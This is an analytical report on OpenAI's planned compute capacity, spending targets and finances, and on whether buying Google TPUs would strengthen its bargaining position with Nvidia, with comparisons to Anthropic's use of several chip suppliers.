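The gigawatt figures in the table, including options and extensions, add up to about 54 GW, which includes nothing for Microsoft or CoreWeave. The real total is probably less than half of that, mainly because many rows describe the same capacity at different layers.

The Ohio campus is the largest case of possible double counting. Nvidia's 16 GW for OpenAI already includes the systems for all 8 GW of equipment there, so adding the two figures gives 24 GW when the correct total is 16 GW. Adding the campus's 10 GW of total power instead would make the error larger.

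TensorWave's 0.46 GW is very probably part of AMD's 6 GW, so the two agreements together total 6 GW. Dina reports that TensorWave is the first neocloud that OpenAI and AMD have publicly named as a provider under their agreement. Contracts with any other providers they name under it will not add to the 6 GW either.

Contract values also overlap. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts, which matches the sum of the Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and Cerebras deals in the table. It lists data-center leases separately because tenants often resell leased space as cloud computing. If Oracle leases a building and rents the machines inside to OpenAI, OpenAI's payments to Oracle already help cover that lease.

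#### Counting places instead of chips

The next table adds up the equipment power, in gigawatts, of the sites where OpenAI's computers will run. This is the safest way to avoid double counting, because every chip needs a building and electricity.

| Place | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's sites, including Abilene | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Amazon, Nvidia servers | 0.4 | 0.4 |
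| Amazon, Trainium | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CoreWeave | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cerebras | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| TensorWave | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Ohio | 4.25 | 8.0 |
| Milam County | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Georgia | 0 | 2.7 |
| Total | About 16 | About 26 |

The low count includes only the first part of the Ohio site and leaves out Georgia, where OpenAI was still trying to win over local opponents in July. The high count assumes that OpenAI uses every option and every site gets built.

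Microsoft's share is the least certain. The high count uses 3.7 GW, the amount Microsoft's contract would buy at Oracle's apparent price, but Nvidia's total suggests a lower figure. Subtracting Ohio's 4.25 GW from Nvidia's 12 GW leaves 7.75 GW for all other sites that use its chips. Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave account for about 6 GW of that, leaving about 1.8 GW for Microsoft. CoreWeave's figure also assumes Oracle's price.

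Neither count includes Google. A million TPUs would need about 1 GW, so even an order as large as Anthropic's first one would add only 4% to 6% to the total.

Counting chips instead gives a higher total. Nvidia's 12 GW, AMD's 6 GW, Broadcom's 10 GW, Amazon's 2 GW and Cerebras's 0.75 GW add up to about 31 GW, or 36 GW with the extensions. Most of the excess comes from AMD's chips and Jalapeño, which together would need 16 GW of data center capacity. TensorWave, Milam County and Georgia could provide only about 4 GW of that. The other 12 GW would have to go into buildings that the table assigns to Nvidia's chips, replace older chips, or wait for new sites. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would spread AMD's chips across its Stargate campuses, so some of them will probably go into Oracle's buildings.

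Any TPUs OpenAI buys will compete for the same space. OpenAI said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it was evaluating more locations across the United States.

### Capacity in use

OpenAI's running capacity is much smaller than either count. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, put it at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Annualized revenue was $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion in the same years. She did not specify whether the gigawatt figures cover whole sites or only the equipment.

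Friar argued that OpenAI's revenue follows its computing power and that more computing in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster. The figures fit that argument, but they would look much the same if demand came first and OpenAI rented machines to keep up. OpenAI's complaint in 2024 that a lack of processing power was delaying its products is better evidence of a shortage.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable figure for 2026. In April it announced that it had passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States, with more than 3 GW added in the previous 90 days. That total included capacity that was not yet running. The Decoder described the 3 GW as contracted and noted that 2 GW of it came from Amazon. OpenAI may also have counted site power, which gives a larger total. The seven Stargate sites that Epoch AI surveyed that month had 9.6 GW of planned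 site power, and most were still under construction.

A rough estimate of OpenAI's computing power in December 2026 is 3 to 5 GW. The 1.9 GW plus the capacity that may have opened since comes to about 4 GW. The additions are up to 0.8 GW at Abilene, up to 0.6 GW at Microsoft's Atlanta site, about 0.4 GW from Amazon's Nvidia servers and up to 0.25 GW from Cerebras. This sum may be too high, because some of the added capacity was already running in 2025 and may be counted twice, and because OpenAI probably shares Atlanta with Microsoft. It may also be too low, because it leaves out Trainium, AMD's first racks and Microsoft's other sites.

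A million TPUs would be a large purchase relative to that range. One gigawatt would increase OpenAI's running capacity by 20% to 33%, so the value of Google's chips depends heavily on whether they arrive before the big sites open.

### Three spending targets

OpenAI has given very different figures for what it plans to spend. In late 2025 Sam Altman said the company planned to invest $1.4 trillion to build 30 GW, according to TweakTown's *Amazon secures $38B deal to provide OpenAI access to NVIDIA GB200, GB300*. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that its compute target was about $600 billion by 2030. It raised this to about $856 billion in a presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, which cites a Financial Times story.

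The $1.4 trillion and $600 billion figures measure different things, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI scaled back its plans. The $1.4 trillion was the cost of building 30 GW, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. The $600 billion, which OpenAI presented in February as a more moderate figure, was what it expected to spend by 2030. A company that starts renting a gigawatt in 2029 will have paid only a small part of its cost by 2030.

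The increase from February to July may also be smaller than it looks. Stan points out that the February figure covered computing power, while the July figure also included infrastructure, so part of the 43% difference could come from the broader definition. However, OpenAI was already discussing the Ohio lease in July and signed it in August, so its plans probably did grow.

At Oracle's apparent price of about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, the spending targets of $600 billion and $856 billion would pay for 45 and 64 gigawatt-years. If capacity grew in a straight line from 1.9 GW at the start of 2026, the smaller sum would take OpenAI to about 16 GW at the end of 2030 and the larger to about 24 GW. Those figures are close to the low and high totals from the count of places. The match is partly luck, because capacity will not grow in a straight line and suppliers' prices differ, but the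 targets and the agreements still seem to imply about the same capacity.

### The delivery timetable

Most of the capacity arrives late. These are the main dates that OpenAI and its suppliers have given, along with Epoch AI's projections for New Mexico and Milam County:

| When | What is due |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | The last two buildings in Abilene, Amazon's Nvidia servers, 0.25 GW from Cerebras, first AMD racks, first Jalapeño chips |
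| 2027 | First TensorWave capacity, more AMD racks, first Trainium4 chips, another 0.25 GW from Cerebras |
| 2028 | Rest of TensorWave, last 0.25 GW of Cerebras's initial contract, full capacity in New Mexico and Milam County, first 0.8 GW in Ohio |
| 2029 and 2030 | Rest of Ohio's first 4.25 GW, wider use of Jalapeño, last AMD purchases that can earn OpenAI shares |
| 2031 and 2032 | Remaining buildings in Ohio |

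The Ohio campus accounts for more than a quarter of both the low and the high count, and none of it opens before 2028. SB Energy also plans to build a $33 billion power plant to supply the campus, according to Deutscher.

OpenAI's computing power roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. If it tripled in each of the next two years, it would grow from 1.9 GW to about 17 GW by the end of 2027, which is more than the low count. The sites cannot open that quickly. Much of the growth in 2027 will depend on Microsoft, Amazon's Trainium chips and Oracle's campus in Shackelford County, Texas.

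#### A shortage now or a forecast for later?

Each explanation fits different agreements. A company that is short of computing power today looks for machines that already exist or buildings that already have power. OpenAI's November 2025 contract with Amazon, which made some GPUs available at once, fits this description. So does its search in September 2026 for facilities of 20 to 30 MW. Each would add about 1% to the capacity OpenAI already runs, so a company with enough capacity would have little reason to look for them.

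The Ohio lease, however, cannot relieve a shortage in 2026 or 2027. OpenAI said it was contracting for the site based on its "projected long-term needs" for training and for meeting growing demand for its products. The lease lasts 20 years, so OpenAI is betting on demand long after today's chips have worn out. AMD's agreement, which runs to 2030, and Broadcom's, which covers several generations of chips, are also based mainly on forecasts.

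OpenAI can be short of computing power and still have 16 GW or more on order, because a new contract does not relieve the shortage until somebody has finished a building, connected the electricity and installed the machines. The Decoder reports that OpenAI paused a project in Britain over high energy costs and dropped one in Norway. It was adding gigawatts in the United States at the same time, which suggests that it was choosing between locations more than cutting back.

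Google's chips would fall between these two groups of agreements in timing. They are unlikely to arrive in quantity before the second half of 2027, which is too late for the present shortage but perhaps a year before the first buildings in Ohio. They would still help if the shortage lasts through 2027 and OpenAI has a powered building ready for them.

### How much goes to inference

OpenAI said in *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) that its expanded work with Nvidia included 3 GW of dedicated inference capacity and 2 GW for training. That 60% share for inference is the best guide to how OpenAI divides its computing between the two, though it covers only one large agreement.

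The other agreements probably raise the share. Jalapeño and Cerebras's machines are for inference, and much of the Trainium capacity will serve customers too, since Amazon intends it partly for the Frontier platform.

If inference (running models) uses 60% of the Nvidia, AMD and Trainium chips and all of the Jalapeño and Cerebras chips, it would account for most of OpenAI's planned computing power. Its share would be about 74% if OpenAI deploys the full 10 GW of Jalapeño, its own chip, and 63% if it deploys only 1 GW.

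These shares are approximate because most of the chips can switch between the two jobs. OpenAI said its Amazon clusters could both serve ChatGPT and train new models. Training also now involves a lot of inference, since a model often writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well.

The split between training and inference affects how safe the orders are. Inference brings in revenue as customers use it, so OpenAI can compare the cost of each new gigawatt with what users pay. A training run earns money only if the resulting model attracts customers later. But a fall in customer use would leave the inference chips idle.

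### Has OpenAI ordered more than it can pay for?

OpenAI could not pay for these agreements from its current revenue. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune in December. At that rate, the $730 billion of signed contracts equals almost 15 years of revenue. In November, The Next Web reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means OpenAI spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue.

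OpenAI's plan depends on rapid growth. The July presentation projected revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, according to 金融界's *OpenAI预计未来五年将烧掉近2800亿美元现金 收入将增长10倍* (2026). Revenue would total $840 billion by the end of 2030, slightly less than the $856 billion for computing and infrastructure, which excludes salaries and other costs. OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in from 2026 to 2030.

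Revenue would have to grow by 77% a year to get from $36 billion to $350 billion. Steady growth at that rate would produce only about $760 billion in total, so the plan requires even faster growth in the early years. Annualized revenue was roughly unchanged in October and November 2026, which is a poor start, though two months are too few to show that growth has stopped.

#### Revenue per gigawatt

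Friar's figures work out to about $10 billion of annualized revenue per gigawatt in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Oracle appears to charge about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. If both figures are roughly right, renting a gigawatt at Oracle's price would have cost more than the revenue OpenAI made per gigawatt in 2025.

If OpenAI earns $10 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, it would need at least 32 GW to reach its revenue target of $350 billion, which is more than the high count of 26 GW. With 16 to 26 GW, it would have to earn $13 billion to $22 billion per gigawatt.

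Better chips make that possible. Epoch AI projects that the New Mexico site will have the computing power of 5.1 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which date from 2022. The site's equipment will draw about 1.6 GW, so each gigawatt will do the work of more than 3 million H100s. A gigawatt would power about 800,000 actual H100s, based on Epoch AI's ratios for Nvidia's newer servers, so a gigawatt in New Mexico should do about four times as much work. But OpenAI's competitors will get better chips too, and may force it to pass much of the gain on to customers through lower prices.

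At Oracle's price, 16 GW would cost about $213 billion a year and 26 GW about $347 billion. If OpenAI reached its revenue target of $350 billion, it could afford the low count, but the high count would take almost all of its revenue. If it reached only half the target, even the low count would cost more than its revenue. These figures are pessimistic for 2030, because not all of this capacity will be running that year and some suppliers charge less than Oracle.

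#### Investors and partners

Investors have so far been willing to cover the losses. In February, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from SoftBank and $30 billion from Nvidia. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a further round in November. If all this money arrives, including the $35 billion that Amazon has made conditional, it will cover $121 billion of the $278 billion. OpenAI could raise the remaining $157 billion by selling about 11% of the company at the November valuation. But if revenue fell short, OpenAI would need more money and investors would probably value it at much less.

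Suppliers and landlords finance much of the rest. Stan notes that OpenAI's projected cash shortfall fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, although its computing budget had risen, and attributes this to the amount that partners finance. Oracle, for example, borrows to build sites and recovers the cost from OpenAI's rent. In November it announced that it had all the funding needed for its current round of investment, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). This funding makes the sites more likely to open but does not improve OpenAI's ability to pay for them.

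Nvidia gave its guarantee in Ohio because of the same weakness. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike*, reports Nvidia's view that leading AI labs may have customers and growing revenue but not the financial standing to commit to large sites alone. OpenAI will pay most of the rent there after 2030, outside the period the July presentation covers.

#### What OpenAI could still cancel

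Friar wrote in January that OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears and keeps its contracts flexible. Several agreements support this: OpenAI has to buy only one of the six gigawatts in its AMD agreement, does not have to use the Cerebras option, and owes rent in Ohio only for finished capacity. It has not published a minimum purchase of Jalapeño chips.

AIStockWire found no public cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts, which matches the total for its largest contracts, with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. The other $42.4 billion, with CoreWeave and Cerebras, is partly cancelable. Anthropic has disclosed $441.7 billion of contracts that it generally cannot cancel. If Oracle's and Microsoft's terms are as strict as Anthropic's, OpenAI can change mainly the later and less certain part of its plans.

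#### More than it can use?

OpenAI could still have a use for capacity it cannot pay for. It was still looking for small sites in September 2026, and in October it was reportedly planning to buy TPUs, so it probably did not expect a surplus in 2027. Its October agreement to sell models through Google's cloud is weak evidence that it did, because a company that cannot serve its existing customers has less reason to look for new ones. But business customers may be worth more to OpenAI than the free users who now take up some of its capacity.

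OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November, perhaps because it ran out of computing power to sell or because customers stopped increasing their spending. If a shortage of computing power was the cause, revenue should start rising again as Abilene's last buildings and the AMD racks come into use. If revenue stays flat while that capacity goes to free users or sits idle, the case for adding Google's chips will be much weaker.

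## Whether more suppliers strengthen OpenAI's bargaining position

OpenAI could gain from Google's chips without buying many of them, if the prospect of losing orders led Nvidia to offer better terms. Google would be what purchasing managers call a second source, an alternative supplier that can meet part of the same need. The value of a second source in a negotiation depends heavily on how much of the need it can meet, and Google can probably meet only a small part of OpenAI's.

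### How a second source limits the price

A buyer that can switch completely will pay its main supplier no more than it would cost to switch and get the same useful work elsewhere. Suppose Alder, the invented AI company, pays its main supplier 100 for each unit of computing. A second supplier charges 70, and adapting Alder's software costs 10 per unit, so Alder could switch for 80. If the main supplier believes Alder would leave, it will cut its price to about 80, and Alder will save 20% without buying anything from the second supplier.

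Prices should be compared for the same amount of useful work, because a chip with a lower price may cost more per unit of work if it spends more time waiting for data. If 70 buys only 0.8 units of work from the second supplier, a full unit costs 87.5. Adding the switching cost raises the limit to 97.5, which removes most of Alder's leverage.

Now suppose the second supplier has chips that work perfectly well but only 20 units to sell, and Alder needs 100. Buying everything from the main supplier costs 10,000. Buying 20 units elsewhere costs 1,600 including the switch, and the other 80 still cost 8,000, for a total of 9,600. Alder would therefore pay the main supplier up to 96 per unit for the whole order, so the saving falls from 20% to 4%.

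The bargaining advantage can disappear altogether if the switching cost is fixed. Engineers have to adapt a model to a new chip only once, whether the company buys 20 units or 100. If that work costs 1,000, it adds 10 per unit to an order of 100 but 50 per unit to an order of 20. Splitting the order would then cost 10,400, and the main supplier would know that the threat was empty.

| What the second supplier can offer | Most Alder would pay the main supplier, per unit | Saving |
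|---|---|---|
| All 100 units | 80 | 20% |
| All 100 units, but each chip does a fifth less work | 97.5 | 2.5% |
| 20 units, with a switching cost of 10 per unit | 96 | 4% |
| 20 units, with a fixed switching cost of 1,000 | 100 | None |

The main supplier must also stand to lose money if Alder buys elsewhere. Suppose each unit sells for 100 and costs the supplier 25 to make, a 75% margin like Nvidia's. If Alder moves 20 units of business elsewhere, the supplier loses 1,500 of gross profit. Cutting its price to 96 on all 100 units would cost it only 400, so it should offer the cut. But if other customers are waiting to pay 100 for those 20 units, it loses nothing when Alder moves them and can refuse to negotiate.

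Google's chips would give OpenAI even less leverage than the second supplier's 20 units give Alder. A million TPUs would need about 1 GW, a twelfth of the 12 GW of Nvidia systems in Huang's estimate of OpenAI's existing and planned commitments. At Alder's prices, and with a switching cost for each unit, an alternative that covers a twelfth of the need would save less than 2%. On Huang's estimate of $600 billion in Nvidia sales, that would still be about $10 billion.

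OpenAI's other suppliers add to the pressure on Nvidia. Its plans with AMD, Broadcom, Amazon and Cerebras come to almost 19 GW, more than it plans to get from Nvidia, although only Amazon's chips have run frontier models on a large scale. The amount of work OpenAI could move away from Nvidia matters more than the number of suppliers. Five suppliers that could each take 2% of the work would threaten Nvidia less than one that could take 20%, and OpenAI would have to adapt its software for each of the five.

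The threat is also effective mainly for orders OpenAI has not yet placed. OpenAI uses most of its Nvidia chips under multi-year contracts with cloud companies, so if Nvidia cut its prices, Oracle or Microsoft might keep the savings until the contracts came up for renewal.

### Did OpenAI save 30%?

In November 2025, Patel and colleagues claimed that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its entire fleet of Nvidia chips before deploying any TPUs. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* described this saving as a discount that OpenAI had negotiated by threatening to switch.

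The word "discount" suggests that Nvidia lowered its prices. Patel and colleagues argued that Nvidia was offering equity investment "rather than cutting prices", so the saving must come from the $100 billion that Nvidia planned to invest in OpenAI. The letter of intent gives enough information to reconstruct the likely calculation:

1. Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion as OpenAI installed 10 GW of its systems, or $10 billion per gigawatt.
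2. If $10 billion is 30% of the price of a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, the full price is about $33 billion.
3. That is close to $35 billion, the low end of Huang's later estimate for the Ohio campus, so the figure is plausible.

The calculation covers only Nvidia's hardware. Adding Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt for construction and land would bring the total to $45 billion and the saving to 22%.

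Nvidia never made that investment. The reported $30 billion that replaced it gives much smaller percentages:

| Investment | Nvidia systems for OpenAI | Price per gigawatt | Investment as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, as planned in 2025 | 10 GW | $33 billion | 30% |
| $30 billion, as reported in 2026 | 10 GW | $33 billion | 9% |
| $30 billion, as reported in 2026 | 12 GW | $33 billion | 7.5% |
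| $30 billion, as reported in 2026 | 12 GW | $50 billion | 5% |

Even these percentages overstate the saving, because they count Nvidia's whole investment as a discount, as if the shares OpenAI gave in return were worthless. If Nvidia paid $10 billion for shares that other investors would have bought for $8 billion, the real discount would be $2 billion, or 6% of a $33 billion gigawatt. If other investors would have paid the full $10 billion, there would be no discount.

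The second case seems closer to what happened in February 2026. SoftBank invested the same amount as Nvidia in the same round, presumably at the same price per share, without selling OpenAI any GPUs. SoftBank does earn money from OpenAI's data centers, so the comparison isn't perfect. OpenAI's valuation rose from roughly $840 billion after the February investments to $1.25 trillion in November, so the value of Nvidia's stake may have risen by almost half, and in hindsight OpenAI sold those shares cheaply.

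Patel and colleagues may still be right that competition from TPUs made Nvidia more willing to invest in OpenAI. OpenAI spends far more than it earns, so it benefits from another large investor even if that investor buys shares at the market price. Although the investment makes it easier for OpenAI to pay for Nvidia's chips, it doesn't lower their price.

Nvidia's accounts don't rule out a private discount. Its gross margin was about 75% when Patel and colleagues wrote and again in the quarter that ended in July 2026, so it evidently had not cut prices for everyone. But a 30% discount for a customer that made up a tenth of its sales would have lowered the margin only to about 74%.

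### Huang's call to Altman

Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s CEO Jensen Huang ‘Scrambled’ To Rescue a Stalled Deal From Collapse*, connects Google's chips to Nvidia's investment more directly, relaying a Wall Street Journal report about the summer of 2025. Talks on a deal between Nvidia and OpenAI had stalled. After a story came out that OpenAI was turning to Google's TPUs, Huang called Altman to ask whether it was true and signaled that he was open to resuming the talks. One person who had spoken to Huang told the Journal that Huang realized Nvidia could help OpenAI by investing in it directly. The companies announced their letter of intent in September.

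Nvidia responded to Zuhair's article by saying that it does not require the companies it invests in to use its technology, but it did not dispute the phone call or the stalled talks. The statement may be literally true, since OpenAI would have been free to use other chips as well. But it is hard to reconcile with the letter, under which Nvidia would have paid each installment only as OpenAI installed more Nvidia systems.

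The Journal's account is better evidence of cause than the timing alone, because Huang apparently asked about TPUs and offered to resume the talks in the same call. If the unnamed sources are right, the news about TPUs probably prompted the call, but it is less clear that the news led to the investment. Nvidia and OpenAI had been negotiating before the story appeared, so both already saw something to gain. OpenAI's need for computing power was also growing quickly for other reasons, and in July the company agreed to develop 4.5 GW of capacity with Oracle.

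The later drop in Nvidia's offer is a reason to doubt that TPUs determined its size. By early 2026 TPUs were a more serious threat to Nvidia than they had been the previous summer, because Anthropic had ordered up to a million of them and Google had trained a leading model, Gemini 3, entirely on them. If the offer to OpenAI had depended mainly on that threat, it should have held steady or grown. Instead it fell from $100 billion to a reported $30 billion, apparently because people at Nvidia were worried about OpenAI's business. The news about TPUs probably got the talks moving sooner, but OpenAI's prospects seem to have mattered more to how much it received.

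### The case against strong leverage

#### Exclusivity in Ohio

In August 2026, OpenAI gave up its choice of chips at its largest planned site, which a buyer in a strong position would be unlikely to do. *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales* (Hess, 2026) described the deal as an exchange of credit guarantees for exclusivity.

However, Nvidia had to offer a guarantee of up to $105 billion to get this, thirty times its exposure on similar guarantees. It would have had less reason to take such a risk if OpenAI had had no realistic alternative, because it would have won the site's business anyway. The deal suggests that OpenAI had leverage and used it to get financing.

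Whether that was a good trade depends partly on what Nvidia charges for the systems. Construction and land for the first 4.25 GW would cost about $51 billion at Epoch AI's rate. If the guarantee lowered the interest rate on that sum by two percentage points, it would save about $1 billion a year, or $5 billion over the five-year life of one generation of chips. Huang expects a generation of systems there to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, so Nvidia could cancel out that saving by charging about 3% more than it would have in open competition. The trade looks much better for OpenAI if lenders would have refused to finance the campus without the guarantee, or if OpenAI negotiated price limits that the companies have not made public.

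#### Other buyers for Google's chips

Google can sell its TPUs to buyers other than OpenAI. Google's own researchers have had to wait for access, as Constantin noted, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033. This demand weakens OpenAI's position with both Google and Nvidia. In the example, if another buyer will pay the second supplier 85, Alder has to match that price instead of paying 70, and the most it would pay its main supplier rises from 80 to 95.

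The counterargument is that shortages end. 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书披露多芯片策略，分析师称或削弱英伟达定价权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story, quotes Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel, as predicting that prices would go into free fall if there were too much capacity. He compared GPUs to airlines, because both cost little to run once someone has paid for the equipment. If OpenAI adapts its software to TPUs now and prices later fall, it could choose the cheapest of several kinds of chip.

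Falling prices would help OpenAI less than they would help a company with few commitments, because OpenAI has signed about $730 billion of contracts during the shortage and would benefit mainly on new orders. A glut of computing power would also probably mean that demand for AI had fallen short of expectations, which would leave OpenAI with less revenue to pay for what it had already ordered.

#### The work of moving a model

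Patrick Moorhead, founder of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy, thinks having several chip platforms gives a company bargaining power, but he told Business Insider that switching between them is still difficult, especially for training. He thinks only the largest AI companies have the resources to do it. Another analyst in the same story, Brad Gastwirth of Circular Technology, said that having more options does not remove Nvidia's advantages in performance, networking and software.

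OpenAI is one of the largest AI companies, and AI models now do much of the work of getting software to run on a new supplier's chips. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to get prompt processing for one model running on AMD's MI355X. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* that this took about three days, compared with up to 12 months previously, and that Claude Mythos Preview wrote almost all the kernels by itself. International Business Times noted in *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026) that this could affect the engineering cost of changing GPU suppliers.

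Anthropic's engineers had also expected a big project before Claude adapted a model to AMD's chips over a weekend, according to 李, in *一周末打通AMD全套适配*.

Cheaper switching matters most when the alternative is small. When switching cost Alder a fixed 1,000, buying 20 units from the second supplier was not worthwhile. If AI cuts that cost to 100, splitting the order lowers Alder's total to 9,500, so its threat to buy elsewhere becomes credible and is worth a 5% discount.

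Anthropic's results do not show that OpenAI can move to TPUs just as quickly. Prompt processing is only the first phase of inference, and Anthropic did not train a new model in those three days. AMD's GPUs are also closer to Nvidia's in design than TPUs are. A company still has to test its models for reliability, train its operators and stock spare parts, and using AI to write kernels does not speed up any of that. Even so, engineering time is probably a much weaker objection than it was when Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025.

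#### Suppliers that finance their customer

OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it brings in from 2026 to 2030, and it relies on its suppliers to cover part of the shortfall. This may make it hard for OpenAI to threaten to leave a supplier. If it quarrels with Nvidia over prices, for example, it risks its relationship with a company that is its shareholder, guarantor and main source of chips.

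OpenAI's dependence also gives it some power, because Nvidia would lose money if OpenAI failed. More importantly, several suppliers have competed to offer it financing. AMD and Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants to acquire shares in them, which is closer to a discount than Nvidia's investment, for which OpenAI has to give up its own shares.

This suggests OpenAI has the most leverage over suppliers that are trying to catch up with Nvidia. AMD and Cerebras needed a famous customer to persuade others that their chips were worth adopting. Google may want OpenAI's business for the same reason, but it already has Anthropic and Meta as customers and so has less need to pay for the publicity.

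Suppliers' financing concessions also give OpenAI a reason to keep buying from them, which leaves it less business to offer other companies. OpenAI earns AMD's shares only by buying AMD's chips, and Amazon's remaining $35 billion depends partly on OpenAI and Amazon continuing to work together.

### What several suppliers have given Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in spreading its work across chips. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it trained and ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, which let it match each job to the most suitable chip. It has since added AMD's GPUs. According to Forlini, Anthropic's share-sale filing describes software that distributes work among all four types of chip, which the company spent years building to keep costs down and depend less on any one supplier.

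Moorhead thinks the ability to move work among four platforms could weaken Nvidia's pricing power, because it gives a customer a stronger negotiating position. Anthropic's threat to move is more credible than OpenAI's, since Anthropic already runs frontier models at scale on three of the four. Patel and colleagues estimate that Google also gave Anthropic a good price for TPUs, but Google has a stake in Anthropic and not in OpenAI.

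Anthropic's accounts give little evidence of whether using several kinds of chip made each unit of computing cheaper. For every dollar of revenue in the first six months of 2025, computing and infrastructure cost the company roughly two dollars. In the same months of 2026, they cost 55 cents per dollar, on revenue of $16.3 billion. But Zinner reports that, according to the filing, the improvement came from revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity Anthropic had already committed to. A company with one supplier and the same growth could have shown much the same result.

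The benefit is easier to see in how much capacity Anthropic has secured. Besides its minimum with Google, it must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and almost $45 billion with Microsoft, according to Sean. The three minimums total $276.2 billion. Google probably could not have supplied all of that computing power alone, because its TPUs are scarce. Ashish Nadkarni, an analyst at IDC, told Business Insider that using several kinds of chip also makes Anthropic less vulnerable to swings in Nvidia's supply.

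Anthropic still needs Nvidia. Insider Monkey's *Anthropic Bet Tens of Billions on AMD* relays an August 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic will spend $45 billion over six years to rent Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. This came a month after its deal with AMD. Forlini reports that Anthropic's agreements for Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029. When Anthropic ran short of computing power in 2026, it could accept whatever capacity was available because it can use four kinds of chip, but that capacity was still expensive.

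Anthropic's contracts also limit how far it can play suppliers off against each other. It owes the $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. If Amazon offered a better price next year, Anthropic could move work from Google to Amazon, but it would still have to pay Google the minimum. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's obligations fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is about as much as its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has its full bargaining power only before it signs a contract and when it needs more capacity than it has already promised to buy.

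Forlini also describes a weakness that OpenAI would share if it bought from Google. Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first and could learn about its business from its orders. Having three large suppliers did not protect Anthropic enough, because all three also compete with it. It is now trying to depend on them less by leasing computing equipment in data centers that other partners will build and manage.

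### Lower price, faster delivery or protection

OpenAI's reason for buying Google's chips could be to pay less for computing, to get more of it sooner, or to protect itself in case another supplier fails, and each reason would leave different evidence.

| Motive | What would support it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower price | A price below Nvidia's for the same work, or better terms from Nvidia | No published price, and no reported concession from Nvidia since October |
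| Faster delivery | TPUs that arrive before OpenAI's other orders, and a powered site for them | Bloomberg's description of the plan, and OpenAI's search for small sites |
| Protection against a supplier's failure | Software that lets OpenAI move important work to TPUs | A job listing that covers both training and inference on TPUs |

Faster delivery is the best-supported reason for the planned purchase. Bloomberg described the plan as part of a bid to "quickly add more AI processing power". This is Bloomberg's explanation, not OpenAI's, but it fits OpenAI's September search for small sites. A new order could take time, but it would probably still arrive before the Ohio campus opens.

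TPUs could plausibly also protect OpenAI from supply problems, but only partly. They would help if Nvidia had a design fault, delayed a new generation or favored other customers. They would help much less if something went wrong at TSMC or the memory makers, which supply both Nvidia and Google, and they would not help if a building or power line were late. 财联社 warned of relying on a single supplier, but presented this as its own commentary, not as the view of anyone at OpenAI.

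The evidence for a lower price is the weakest, because The Information could not learn the financial terms and the savings estimated for Anthropic may not carry over to OpenAI. If OpenAI mainly wanted to put pressure on Nvidia, it might not need to buy the chips, since a rental contract and a news story were apparently enough to get Huang to call in 2025.

The size of the order would help show whether OpenAI wants more computing power or a stronger bargaining position with Nvidia. Ten thousand TPUs would hardly relieve a shortage, but they would let OpenAI keep its models running on a second platform and remind Nvidia that OpenAI could switch suppliers. An order for several hundred thousand would make sense only if OpenAI needed the computing power.
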